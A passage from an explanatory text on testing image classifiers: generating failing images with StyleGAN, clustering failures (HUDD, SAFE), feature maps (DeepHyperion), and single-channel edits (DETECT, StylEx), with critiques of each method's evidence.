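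This makes a shortage of suitable training images a plausible defect, but the detectors may have improved partly because they learned the labelling models' way of drawing outlines. The same pair of AI models proposed the vehicle outlines for both the generated images and the added photographs, before a person approved them. The gains in average precision were measured on the generated images that had revealed the weaknesses, not on new real ones. Labelling the random images with the same procedure would have tested this explanation.

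### Using failures without explaining them

Developers may not need an explanation of the failure. They can use a failing image with an agreed label as a regression test, rerunning it after every change to check that the mistake hasn't come back. They can also add the image to the training data and retrain the model to correct the mistake.

Both uses work even when the cause is unknown, but a test can pass while the flaw remains. Suppose retraining raises the constant in the first glasses detector from 1 to 1.3 and changes nothing else. The failing face now scores 0.1 and passes the test. But the detector is as sensitive to eyebrows as before, and a face that differs from the seed only in having its eyebrows raised by 0.9 scores −0.05 and fails. Searches that stop at the first failure are especially likely to produce such misleading tests, because they pick images that lie just beyond the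 decision boundary.

Retraining on many failures should make such superficial corrections less likely, and the reported results are encouraging. Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of a glasses detector on both original photographs and generated images. Its accuracy on generated images not used in retraining rose from 93.5% to 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary test photographs stayed at 99.7%. Zohdinasab also improved several systems by retraining them on generated failures, without making them worse at their original tasks.

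Neither experiment shows that unexplained failures are enough. Chen and colleagues had already sorted their images by whether the changed feature was relevant, and Zohdinasab had generated failures with chosen features. The perfect score was also measured on images made by the same generator as the retraining images, so it is weak evidence about mistakes on new photographs. Adding photographs of people with and without glasses at every eyebrow height would correct the glasses detector more directly, since it should push the eyebrow weight towards zero. But the developers would have to know that the detector uses eyebrow height before they could choose which photographs to collect.

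## Finding common traits in groups of failures

Several methods collect many failures, sort them into groups and leave a person to work out what the members of each group share. A group can suggest a cause that a single failure can't. For example, if most of a hundred faces that a glasses detector misclassifies have raised eyebrows, developers might suspect that the detector depends on eyebrow height.

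### Grouping failures by internal relevance

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) presented an early method of this kind, HUDD, in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. They developed it with IEE, which makes sensing systems for cars. One of IEE's networks classifies a driver's gaze into one of eight directions, such as "top left", from an image of the eye.

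For each image that the network gets wrong, HUDD calculates how much each internal unit contributed to the answer. It starts with the score of the chosen class and passes this relevance back one layer at a time. Each unit's relevance is divided among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received inputs of 2 and 1 from two units, those units get 4 and 2. HUDD uses the heatmaps of internal layers, which contain one score per unit, rather than the ordinary pixel heatmap that continuing to the first layer would give. For one layer of AlexNet, the design that the gaze network follows, the heatmap contains 169 × 256, or 43,264, scores.

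HUDD then measures the Euclidean distance between every two heatmaps. Each image starts as its own cluster, and HUDD repeatedly merges the clusters that fit together best. It picks the number of clusters beyond which further splitting hardly makes them tighter. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

The gaze network misclassified 5,371 test images, which HUDD sorted into 16 clusters. An engineer who looks at five images from each cluster sees only 80, or 1.5% of the failures. In some clusters, the pupil was barely visible. In others, the gaze was close to the border between two directions. In another, the eye looked straight ahead, a direction the network had no class for. These failures need different fixes. More training images may help with borderline gazes, but the network can't classify a gaze as straight ahead until somebody adds that class.

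To check whether the clusters pointed to plausible causes, Fahmy and colleagues used images from simulators, which record settings such as gaze angle and head position. They listed in advance the values likely to cause failures. A cluster passed if one listed setting varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all the failures, and its average in the cluster was close to one of the listed values. For gaze, 13 of 15 clusters passed, compared with 8 of 14 for a network that detects closed eyes and 15 of 17 for one that recognises head position. In the other two head-position clusters, the faces showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Teeth weren't on the list, so clustering can reveal traits that engineers didn't expect.

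The test was lenient, though. The borders between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, and an average within 11.25 degrees of a border counted as close, so half of all possible angles qualified. The test also didn't measure how often the network was right about images with the same trait.

HUDD also uses the clusters to choose new images for retraining. Across six networks, this raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points more than the better of two methods that picked the same number of images at random. For head position, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 68.1% with HUDD and to 66.7% with the better random method, so most of the gain came from retraining on extra images of any kind.

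### Grouping failures by appearance

HUDD needs access to the network's internal units, which a company that buys a finished network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, which needs only the failing images. SAFE feeds them to VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 512 numbers describing its visual features. A standard statistical method then compresses these to 256 numbers.

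SAFE then uses DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, to find crowded regions. In the head-position experiment, a region counted as crowded if at least nine images lay within a distance of 0.9. Crowded regions that touch form one cluster, which can have any shape, and DBSCAN discards isolated images as noise. It sorted 1,580 failures into 20 clusters.

Attaoui and colleagues compared SAFE with HUDD using almost the same test. The table also shows how many of the listed troublesome values appeared in at least one cluster. SAFE's figures are medians over ten separately trained networks.

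| Network | Clusters with a plausible cause, SAFE / HUDD | Listed values found, SAFE / HUDD |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 86% / 86% | 92% / 71% |
| Closed eyes | 100% / 57% | 64% / 50% |
| Head position | 90% / 88% | 80% / 60% |

SAFE did at least as well everywhere, but it uses the model under test only to find out which images fail. Its features come from VGG16, whereas HUDD's heatmaps come from the model under test. A SAFE cluster therefore shows that some failures have similar VGG16 features, but not that the model under test responded to what they have in common.

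Both methods rely on people to name the trait. Attaoui and colleagues tested this step with 19 PhD students, who looked at 5, 10 and 15 images from different clusters. They chose the right trait 89% of the time with 5 images, 84% with 10 and 74% with 15. The decline could be due to chance, but larger samples are also more likely to include images that don't fit. The students ticked descriptions on a prepared list, such as "The eyes are abnormally open". Engineers with a new network have no such list, so they have to think of the trait themselves, which is harder than recognising it.

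### Testing clusters on known causes

The true causes of a network's failures are usually unknown, so it is hard to tell whether clusters match those causes. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) created failures with known causes. They took images that six car-related networks had handled correctly and altered them to make the networks fail, for example by adding a face mask, blurring the image or darkening it. This gave 29 combinations of network and cause. They mixed the altered images with ordinary failures and tried 99 ways of clustering them, including versions of HUDD and SAFE.

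The recommended version of SAFE compresses the VGG16 features with UMAP, a method that keeps similar images close together. Averaged over the six networks, its purity was 94.3% and its coverage was 96.7%. Purity is the share of a cluster's images that have its most common cause, and coverage is the share of causes that make up at least 90% of some cluster.

Methods that used heatmaps or autoencoders had a median cluster purity of about 65%, compared with 80% for methods that used features from networks like VGG16. Attaoui and colleagues explain that a heatmap shows which parts of the image mattered, so it can't capture noise, blur or darkness that affects every pixel. Two blurred faces may end up in different clusters because a shadow falls on the mouth in one and on the eyes in the other.

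Rare causes were harder to find. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the failures, the recommended method's coverage dropped from 100% to 85%. No method did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because rare failures may be dangerous.

The recommended method also produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it found, or about six per cause. An engineer might therefore see six clusters of dark images, and counting each as a separate fault would greatly overestimate the number of faults. Methods based on the K-means algorithm, which tends to make clusters of similar size, produced 18 to 24 clusters but missed 31% to 48% of the causes.

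The purity and coverage figures probably overstate the method's performance, because a mask or a heavy blur is easy to see. For the networks' own failures, Attaoui and colleagues had to assume the causes, such as a gaze close to a border. On these failures, the recommended method's purity was 87%, while HUDD's heatmaps combined with UMAP and DBSCAN produced the purest clusters, at 92%. So neither kind of input is best for every type of failure. Engineers still had to name the traits, a step that a later tool, SeFaR, automates.

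### Clustering generated tests in latent space

HUDD and SAFE sort failures that a tester already has. In 2025, Speth, Jasper and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich combined this sorting with the search for failures in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder on German traffic signs. Its decoder receives the type of sign along with the latent vector, so the vector's 16 coordinates can describe traits that all signs share, such as brightness and size.

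To make a test, the program picks a sign and a random latent vector with every coordinate between −1 and 1. For each coordinate, it calculates whether raising or lowering the value would make the classifier's answer worse, then moves the coordinate by 0.05 in that direction. It repeats this 20 times, keeping each coordinate within 0.5 of its starting value. The calculation uses the classifier's gradients, so the method needs access to the classifier's internals.

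On one traffic-sign classifier, 76% of these tests failed, compared with 8% of tests from random latent vectors. On a more accurate classifier, the figures were 44% and 2%. Almost every test of the "Bicycles Crossing" sign failed, but only 2.6% of the "No Entry" tests did, perhaps because the "No Entry" design is so distinctive. The study counted a test as a failure whenever the classifier didn't predict the requested sign, and it reports no check that people could still recognise that sign.

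The program then takes the tests on which the classifier gave the correct sign a low probability and clusters their latent vectors. The decoder can turn the centre of each cluster into an image for an engineer to inspect.

Speth and colleagues tested the method on a defect they had introduced deliberately. They trained a classifier on a dataset in which the images with bright edges, about 10% of the training set, had wrong labels. They then calculated the average latent vector of bright-edged images and measured each cluster centre's distance from it as the largest difference in any coordinate. For the "No Passing" sign, the faulty classifier produced a large cluster of 385 tests at a distance of 0.41. All three clusters from the correctly trained classifier were more than 1.09 away. The centre of the large cluster decoded into a sign with a bright surround.

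This comparison of two classifiers is better evidence than a cluster alone, because the cluster appeared only in the one with a known defect. But a tester looking for an unknown defect has no correct version to compare with. From the cluster, the tester might suspect that bright surroundings cause failures, but couldn't tell that wrong labels are to blame.

The method can find only traits that the autoencoder has learned to represent. Speth and colleagues chose brightness partly because their autoencoder already encoded it. They also tried CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but the autoencoder's images were too blurred to test a classifier on.

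### Maps of measurable features

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) worked in the opposite order, choosing the features first and then generating tests for as many combinations of them as possible. Their tool draws a grid on which, for example, one axis measures how bold a digit is and the other how broken its strokes are. If boldness runs from 0 to 200 bright pixels and the axis has 25 cells, each cell covers 8 pixels, and a digit with 60 bright pixels goes into the cell for 56 to 63.

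DeepHyperion uses the same Bézier curve representation of digits as DeepJanus, and the same margin to measure how close a digit is to being misread. It picks a filled cell at random, slightly changes the digit in it, and measures the new digit's features to find the matching cell. If that cell is empty or holds a digit that is further from failing, the new digit goes there. Because DeepHyperion picks filled cells at random instead of always starting from the worst failure, the search spreads across the grid.

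DeepHyperion also records how many of the digits generated for each cell failed. It highlights a cell if more than 80% of its digits failed and the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate is above 65%. With a 95% interval, 9 failures out of 10 wouldn't be enough, but 18 out of 20 would. On a map made from handwritten 5s, thin digits that leaned to the left were very likely to fail. Testers can read this off the axes without searching the images for a shared trait.

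Some highlighted cells may contain digits that are no longer 5s. Zohdinasab and colleagues noticed that bold 5s were hard for the network when part of the stroke formed a circle, since they could then pass for a 6 or a 9.

A feature can also describe the failure itself. For a simulated self-driving car, mapping tests by two features of the road, the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest one, revealed no clear region of failures. Adding the car's average position in the lane revealed one. But failure here means leaving the lane, so a car that keeps driving near the edge is already close to failing, and the map doesn't show why it drives there.

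People have to choose the features, which takes work. Three of the researchers looked at 630 handwritten digits and agreed on four features: boldness, smoothness, broken strokes and slant. They then looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The correlation between formula and rating was 0.90 for broken strokes, 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for slant, so the slant axis only loosely matches what people see. They dropped smoothness, which had a correlation of 0.05. Photographs are harder because a tester would need a formula for traits such as "partly hidden" or "cluttered background", and a way to change the image that keeps it valid. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be difficult to use on complex inputs.

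Three later tools built on this work. One of them, DeepHyperion-CS, which Zohdinasab describes in her 2024 thesis, is more likely to alter inputs that have already helped fill the map. On the map of slant and broken strokes, it found failures in an average of 128 cells with no training images, and in 48 cells where the network had handled the training images correctly. Missing training data could explain the failures in the first group of cells but not the second, at least at the level of detail of these two features.

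In DeepAtash, the tester chooses a cell by giving a range for each of two features, and the program searches for varied failures inside that cell. This is useful if, for example, a deployed network starts to receive thin, slanted digits that were rare in its training data. The tester controls the two features to within the width of the cell, but everything else about the digit can still vary.

DeepTheia extracts the features from what a network has learned about the images, so people don't have to define them, and it generates new images with a diffusion model. This lets it work on photographs too. People judged the images within a cell to be similar, but the axes no longer have names, so somebody has to work out what each cell means, as with HUDD's clusters.

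### Finding shortcuts behind correct answers

A network can also give the right answer for a bad reason, in which case there is no failure to sort. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), introduced by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, a year before HUDD, looks for such shortcuts. It analyzes all the images of one class, including those the classifier gets right.

SpRAy makes a pixel heatmap for each image with the relevance method that HUDD later used, then shrinks all the heatmaps to the same small size. It links each heatmap to the ones most like it and looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. This step is called spectral clustering because it uses the eigenvalues, or spectrum, of a matrix built from the links. Each completely separate group produces one eigenvalue of zero, so if the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is much larger, there are probably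 four groups. A person then looks at the heatmaps in each group.

This is how Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse classifier that relied on a photographer's mark. In one group of horse pictures, the heatmaps were bright around the mark instead of the horse. When they pasted the mark onto a picture of a car, the model classified it as a horse. This edit confirmed that the mark affected the classifier's output, which the clusters had only suggested.

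Like other methods based on heatmaps, SpRAy is better at finding shortcuts tied to a place in the image than those involving lighting or colour. Chen and colleagues later used it as a baseline for DETECT, their generator that changes one feature at a time.

### Comparing failures with passing tests

Suppose 60 of 100 failing images have dark backgrounds. An engineer reviewing the failures would probably notice this and might blame the dark backgrounds. But if 600 of 1,000 passing images also have them, images with dark backgrounds fail at the same rate as the others, so the backgrounds don't explain the failures.

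| Background | Failing | Passing | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 60 | 600 | 9.1% |
| Bright | 40 | 400 | 9.1% |

If only 200 of the passing images were dark, 23% of dark images would fail (60 of 260), compared with 5% of bright ones (40 of 840), and darkness would be worth investigating. The 100 failures are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only failures can distinguish the two cases.

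HUDD and SAFE form their clusters from failures alone, so the clusters don't show whether passing images share the same traits. Fahmy and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the clusters to select new images for retraining. Every new image is nearest to some cluster, even if the network handles it correctly, so they had to limit how many images they assigned to each cluster. A tester could check for this problem by running the passing images through the same steps and counting how many land in each cluster. If a cluster contains as large a share of the passes as of the failures, it does not help explain the failures.

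The Munich experiment shows how common a trait can be before any search begins. About 1,000 of 2,000 random tests had bright edges, compared with about 1,200 of 2,000 "No Passing" tests from a search on a classifier trained with 30% wrong labels. The search raised the share only from 50% to 60%, so the higher count alone is not strong evidence. Comparing failure rates is more informative here, because the faulty classifier did worse on bright-edged images even in the random sample.

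DeepHyperion's maps come closer to what is needed because they count passes as well as failures in each cell. However, the confidence interval treats the tests in a cell as independent, when many are slightly altered copies of one another. Twenty slight variants of one failing digit are weaker evidence than twenty failing digits written by different people, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

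Any search for failures concentrates its tests on some kinds of input, so the size of a cluster doesn't show how often that failure will happen in use. For example, if a classifier fails on 25% of dark images and 10% of bright ones, a search that generates 800 dark images and 200 bright ones will find 200 dark failures and 20 bright ones. Dark images then make up 91% of the failures. But if only 100 of every 1,000 images in use are dark, the classifier will fail on 25 dark images and 90 bright ones, so dark images will make up only 22% of the failures.

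A tester who knows how common dark images are in actual use can correct for this by multiplying each region's failure rate by its share of real inputs. But the failure rates may be too high, because a search also favours the hardest images within each region. To measure how often dark images fail in actual use, the tester needs a random sample of them from real inputs.

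## Changing one feature at a time

When the faces in a cluster of failures all have raised eyebrows, developers may suspect that the eyebrows cause the failures. They can test this by changing only the eyebrows on a face. DETECT, the test generator by Chen and colleagues, makes such edits automatically by changing single numbers inside StyleGAN. Many of these numbers control just one visible trait.

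### Style channels

Each StyleGAN layer that builds the image receives the intermediate vector w and works with a stack of channels, which are grids of numbers that carry different visual patterns. The layer converts w into one style parameter per channel, which sets the weight of that channel's pattern. Researchers call the space of all these parameters S space, or StyleSpace.

A coordinate of S affects only one channel, unlike a coordinate of w, which can affect every channel in every layer. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) counted 9,088 coordinates in S, compared with 512 in W, for a model that produces faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Changing 3,040 of the S coordinates shifts the colours of the image but not its shapes, because they belong to steps that turn patterns into colours.

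To measure disentanglement, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and labelled them with classifiers trained on CelebA. They then predicted 31 attributes, such as smiling and grey hair, from the latent coordinates and examined which coordinates each prediction relied on. A coordinate scores 1 if it helps to predict only one attribute and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The average was 0.31 for Z, 0.54 for W and 0.75 for S. A second measure, which checks whether each attribute depends on a single coordinate, gave 0.21 for Z, 0.57 for W and 0.87 for S.

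Locatello and colleagues' theorem means that this separation isn't guaranteed, so 0.75 is a result for one trained face model. The score also depends on the method of measurement. S scored 0.63 when Wu and colleagues fed a different w to each layer, which produced less natural faces and left 25 usable attributes. Neither score covers traits that the classifiers couldn't label, such as the direction of the light. The classifiers are also biased. Wu and colleagues found that a lipstick classifier might label a man wearing lipstick as "no lipstick".

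They also looked for channels that control only one attribute. For each of 26 attributes, they inspected the 30 most promising channels, and for 16 attributes they found at least one such channel. Grey hair had one and glasses had four. They found none for youth, which goes together with smoother skin and darker hair in their face images. The separation seems weaker outside faces. About 31% of the pattern channels in the face model consistently affected one region of the image, such as the mouth or the hair, compared with 15% in a model of cars and 8% in a model of bedrooms.

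### How DETECT finds and sorts channels

DETECT generates a random face and records the detector's logit for "glasses". It then calculates the gradient of that logit with respect to the 9,088 style channels, which estimates how much a small change in each channel would raise or lower the logit. Chen and colleagues preferred to average the gradient over ten slightly noisy copies of the face. This took 5.8 seconds per face, while changing the channels one by one took 140 seconds and found channels with less effect. DETECT keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each coarse or middle layer and the top 5 in each fine layer.

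Next, it changes one of these channels by a fixed step of 10, in the direction that should weaken the detector's answer, and generates the face again. If the logit changes enough, DETECT counts the channel as influential. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, then receives the original face, the changed face and a mask that highlights the difference. Its only task is to identify whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. DETECT repeats this for several faces and labels the channel by majority vote.

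Formally, the labels mean the following:

- A feature is task-relevant if at least one pair of images differs only in that feature and has different correct labels.
- A feature is task-irrelevant if no such pair exists.
- An irrelevant feature is spurious if, for at least one pair x and x′ that differ only in that feature, |F(x′) − F(x)| > τ.

F is the logit of the expected class and τ is a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set to 40% of the size of the original logit. Suppose a face has a logit of 5, so that τ is 2, and DETECT tries three channels:

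| Visible change | New logit | Change in logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker hair | 4.1 | 0.9 | Not influential |
| Lower eyebrows, same glasses | 2.6 | 2.4 | Spurious |
| No glasses | −3.0 | 8.0 | Relevant |

After the eyebrow edit, the detector still predicts "glasses", with a confidence of 93% instead of 99%. DETECT therefore labels a feature spurious even when changing it causes no misbehaviour. The threshold is also easier to reach when the detector's initial confidence is low. If the logit starts at 0.5, a drop to 0.29 is enough, although the confidence falls only from 62% to 57%.

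DETECT runs a second search on relevant channels. If the step changed the detector's answer, DETECT adjusts the step's size by hill climbing, trying small adjustments and keeping those that help, until it finds the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The vision-language model then labels the new face as having glasses, not having them or being ambiguous. Without this label, a tester couldn't tell whether the detector had made a mistake or had correctly responded to the glasses disappearing.

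DETECT can't fully check whether a feature meets the definition of irrelevant, because that would require knowing that no change to the feature ever alters the correct label, and DETECT tests only a handful of faces at one step size. For example, Chen and colleagues list frame style among the spurious features of one detector. Glasses with thinner frames are still glasses, but if a channel can thin the frames until they vanish, frame style is relevant by definition. Lower confidence as the frames get fainter may also be a reasonable response to weaker evidence.

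### Speed and distance from the boundary

Chen and colleagues compared DETECT with Mimicry, which blends whole images in W space, using 50 random seeds per task. They also tested DETECT*, a simplified version that skips the relevance check and searches every sensitive channel for a changed answer. They used only DETECT* for cars and dog breeds. Their car generator makes only cars, so they treated every change as irrelevant. For dogs, they didn't trust a general vision-language model to tell breeds apart.

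In the table, lower is better except for structural similarity, which compares shapes and textures in the original and changed images.

| Task | Tool | Seconds | Pixel distance | Structural similarity | Distance from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | DETECT | 1.3 | 0.084 | 0.730 | 0.035 |
| Glasses | DETECT* | 1.3 | 0.088 | 0.731 | 0.060 |
| Glasses | Mimicry | 96.8 | 0.250 | 0.420 | 2.996 |
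| Gender | DETECT | 1.3 | 0.098 | 0.668 | 2.442 |
| Gender | DETECT* | 3.8 | 0.115 | 0.714 | 0.566 |
| Gender | Mimicry | 96.3 | 0.247 | 0.415 | 1.867 |
| Cars | DETECT* | 3.2 | 0.094 | 0.759 | 0.644 |
| Cars | Mimicry | 51.0 | 0.251 | 0.332 | 0.259 |
| Dog breeds | DETECT* | 3.7 | 0.073 | 0.819 | 0.457 |
| Dog breeds | Mimicry | 12.3 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.422 |

According to the abstract, DETECT beats Mimicry at finding the decision boundary. It is clearly better on the glasses task, but on gender only the simplified version beats Mimicry. On cars Mimicry gets closer to the boundary, and on dogs there is no clear difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that perceived gender involves broader changes than a few relevant channels can produce, and that the car detector is hard to fool without changing coarse features.

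DETECT changes the image less largely because it edits one channel, while Mimicry mixes two pictures. It is faster partly because it uses gradients, which require access to the detector's internals, whereas Weißl and colleagues built Mimicry to work from a classifier's outputs alone. The 1.3 seconds also probably leaves out part of the work, because the time reported for a single face in the screening experiment is more than four times as long. The full version also takes no longer than the simplified one on glasses, although it should if the time included questions to a vision-language model.

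### Counting relevant and spurious channels

Chen and colleagues then used DETECT to compare two accurate glasses detectors. One is ResNet50, a convolutional network that they retrained in full on CelebA. The other is SWAG, a transformer whose main part they left frozen. They generated 88 faces for each detector and calculated a relevance ratio, the share of influential channels that are relevant. They counted only channels that were influential on more than one face.

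| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test photographs | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Edits that passed the threshold | 548 | 524 |
| Edits kept | 415 | 168 |
| Relevant / spurious edits | 329 / 86 | 55 / 113 |
| Distinct channels kept | 94 | 60 |
| Relevant / spurious channels | 68 / 36 | 39 / 56 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The ratios suggest that SWAG depends more on irrelevant features, which its accuracy doesn't show. However, both models have more channels labeled relevant or spurious than were kept. ResNet50 has 68 relevant and 36 spurious channels, or 104 in total, but only 94 were kept. SWAG has 95 in total, but only 60 were kept. The most likely explanation is that some channels appear in both groups because changing them removed the glasses from some faces but not others. If so, at least 35 of SWAG's 60 channels don't have one consistent meaning.

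The size of the gap also depends on what one counts. The share of distinct channels that were relevant is nearly equal for the two models, at 0.72 for ResNet50 and 0.65 for SWAG, but counting edits instead gives 0.79 and 0.33. SWAG's figures also cover only a third of its influential edits, because the other two thirds involved channels that mattered for only one face.

Even if channels were counted consistently, the relevance ratio would depend partly on the generative model. Suppose a detector responds to glasses, eyebrows and lighting. If StyleGAN has four channels for glasses and one for each of the others, the ratio is 4/6, or 0.67. If another generative model has one channel for each, the same detector's ratio is 0.33. Because ResNet50 and SWAG were tested with the same generative model, comparing their ratios is more informative than looking at either one alone.

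DETECT's fixed step also complicates comparisons between channels. It adds or subtracts 10 everywhere, on the grounds that style parameters stay within stable ranges. Wu and colleagues instead scaled each change to the channel's normal spread when they compared changes to different colour channels. If one channel normally varies by about 5 and another by about 1, the same step is modest for the first and extreme for the second, so the second may look influential because its edit was unusually large.

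Errors by the vision-language model also affect the ratio directly. To check for them, Chen and colleagues collected 1,069 answers from 69 people on Mechanical Turk. Most of the models they tried came close to human agreement on whether a single face had glasses. Deciding whether an edit had changed the glasses was harder, and this is the judgement that separates relevant from spurious channels. The participants didn't check the names that Chen and colleagues give to spurious features, such as "eyebrow height".

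Those names support the study's most general claim, that fully retrained convolutional networks overfit to local details while weakly supervised transformers rely on global ones. ResNet50's main spurious features included frame style, eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG's included face width, lighting and exposure. These lists describe two trained networks that differ in several ways besides architecture, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to other networks. Even a second training run of each network could produce different lists.

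They also ran their own version of SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. The eigenvalues suggested nine clusters, but a plot of the heatmaps showed one mostly continuous cloud. Many heatmaps were bright around the glasses, and a person couldn't tell from them whether the detector was using the glasses or something next to them. SpRAy's failure doesn't confirm the features that DETECT found, because nobody knew in advance what the detectors relied on. Speth and colleagues deliberately mislabelled bright-edged traffic signs to see whether their method would find the problem. A glasses detector with a planted shortcut would test DETECT and SpRAy in the same way.

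The repair experiment raised ResNet50's accuracy on held-out generated faces from 93.5% to 100%. The vision-language model labeled these faces, so 100% means that ResNet50 agreed with that model on every one. The held-out faces were also a random fifth of the generated set, and a random split can put one variant of a face in the training data and another in the test, which makes the test easier. Running DETECT on the repaired detector would show whether eyebrow height still changes its logit, but the study reports only accuracy.

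### What changing one channel can establish

A single-channel edit can show that changing an input feature caused a classifier's output to change. StyleGAN normally adds a little random noise at each layer, and Wu and colleagues saw that changing this noise alone slightly altered hair, skin and the classifiers' logits. If a tester keeps the noise fixed, the original and edited images are generated from the same numbers except for one style parameter, so changing that parameter must have caused the change in the logit. To attribute the logit change to eyebrow height, however, the tester must also assume that the channel changed nothing else that affects the detector's output.

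The result applies to one face and one step, so it doesn't show how often raised eyebrows cause mistakes in ordinary photographs.

One-channel edits can also miss part of the explanation. The glasses detector in the earlier example, with the logit 1 + 2g − 1.5b − l, failed only when the frames became thinner, the eyebrows rose and the light grew brighter, all at once. Its seed has a logit of 1, so DETECT's threshold would be 0.4. Raising the eyebrows lowers the logit by 0.6, which exceeds the threshold, but thinner frames and brighter light lower it by only 0.3 each. DETECT would therefore report the eyebrows and omit two changes that the failure also required.

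### StylEx and other forerunners

Chen and colleagues describe StyleGAN's fine-grained control over image features as "a capability not yet explored in prior work". That may be true of tools published as test generators, but researchers who explain classifiers had used this kind of control years earlier. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues changed specific characteristics of GAN-generated faces and measured how a smile classifier's output changed. Google researchers presented the closest forerunner, StylEx, in *Explaining in Style* (2021), which DETECT's reference list doesn't include.

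StylEx also changes single style channels and records the effect on a classifier. Its search, AttFind, takes a set of images that the classifier doesn't assign to a chosen class, such as "dog". It moves every channel up and down on every image, averages the change in the logit for "dog", and ranks the channel with the largest average first. AttFind then sets aside the images on which that channel had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest, so that later channels affect images that earlier ones didn't affect much. It discards channels that raise the logit whichever way they move.

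The Google researchers note that one can view this average as an estimate of the average causal effect, the standard measure of how much an intervention changes an outcome across a population. A claim about the average effect is broader than DETECT's threshold supports, since one face is enough to meet DETECT's definition of a spurious feature. The population here consists of generated images, so the average may differ for real photographs.

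StylEx can also explain a single image by combining channels. It picks the most influential channel, then the channel that adds most to its effect, and continues until the classifier's prediction flips. For one image of a diseased leaf, three changes that each had a small effect were enough to flip the prediction when combined. This search would find the contributions of the frames and the light in the glasses example.

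DETECT and StylEx differ mainly in their generative model. DETECT takes an existing StyleGAN and adjusts it to the dataset. StylEx trains a new one for each classifier and penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for an image and for the StyleGAN's reconstruction of it. To test whether this training helped, the researchers also ran AttFind on a standard StyleGAN2. For each of 1,000 images, they checked whether changing up to ten channels could flip the classifier's prediction.

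| Classifier | Flipped with standard StyleGAN2 | Flipped with StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and diseased leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Eye disease in retinal scans | 0.0% | 100% |

The special training made almost no difference for faces, which supports Chen and colleagues' use of a ready-made model there. On retinal scans, the standard model generated only healthy eyes, so no edit could produce the signs of disease that the classifier was trained to detect. A tester who ran DETECT with such a model might find no influential channels and wrongly conclude that the classifier was robust.

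StylEx also has more direct evidence that people understand its channels. Participants watched animations of two channels, then recognised one of them on a new image 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. When other participants described the top channel for a classifier of perceived age, all of them used the word "glasses". The classifier seems to depend on glasses, which few people would want in an age classifier.

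StylEx doesn't determine whether a feature is relevant to the task. The later *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to DETECT on this point. It tests several classifiers, including a ResNet50 that detects glasses on CelebA faces. A user types in attributes, and the tool, ZOOM, finds the matching directions in S space using CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in one shared space. ZOOM searches along each direction for the largest effect on the classifier and uses CLIP to penalise edits that add or remove glasses. This is meant to prevent relevant changes, whereas DETECT separates them from irrelevant ones afterwards. Luo and colleagues also retrained the classifier on the resulting faces.

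Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, removed the need to type in attributes. Their tool searches S space for edits that mislead the classifier, uses CLIP to compare the images before and after editing, and picks the best-matching descriptions from a list written by a language model. It also combines results from StyleGAN and diffusion models, so the diagnosis depends less on the quirks of one generative model. Chen and colleagues could do the same to find out whether their relevance ratios hold with a different generator.

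The idea of changing one style channel and observing the classifier comes from StylEx. DETECT is new in how it combines sorting the influential channels by relevance, using the irrelevant ones to test robustness and the relevant ones to search for the decision boundary, and turning both into labelled tests.

### Changing the image and the text

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input, and a tester can change either. If the model gives a wrong answer after both have changed, the new image might have caused the mistake by itself, or the new wording might have. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) separates these cases by testing each change alone before testing them together.

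One of their examples is a photograph of donuts with a question about their colour. VLTest shifted the shading of the donuts and reworded the question without changing its meaning. The four tests gave these answers:

| Image | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Brown |
| Changed | Original | Brown |
| Original | Reworded | Brown |
| Changed | Reworded | Yellow |

The model handles each change correctly on its own and fails only when they are combined. In Bertossi's terms, each change has a responsibility of 1/2, because it needs one other change to flip the answer.

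VLTest changes images with an autoencoder similar to the one in LATTE, an earlier tool by two of the same researchers. The autoencoder encodes an image as a 32 by 32 grid of codebook entries. VLTest takes the 15 most frequent entries, replaces each with a different entry wherever it occurs, and decodes the new grid. Unlike LATTE, VLTest rules out failures caused by decoding alone, because it uses the decoded version of the photograph as the "original" in all four tests.

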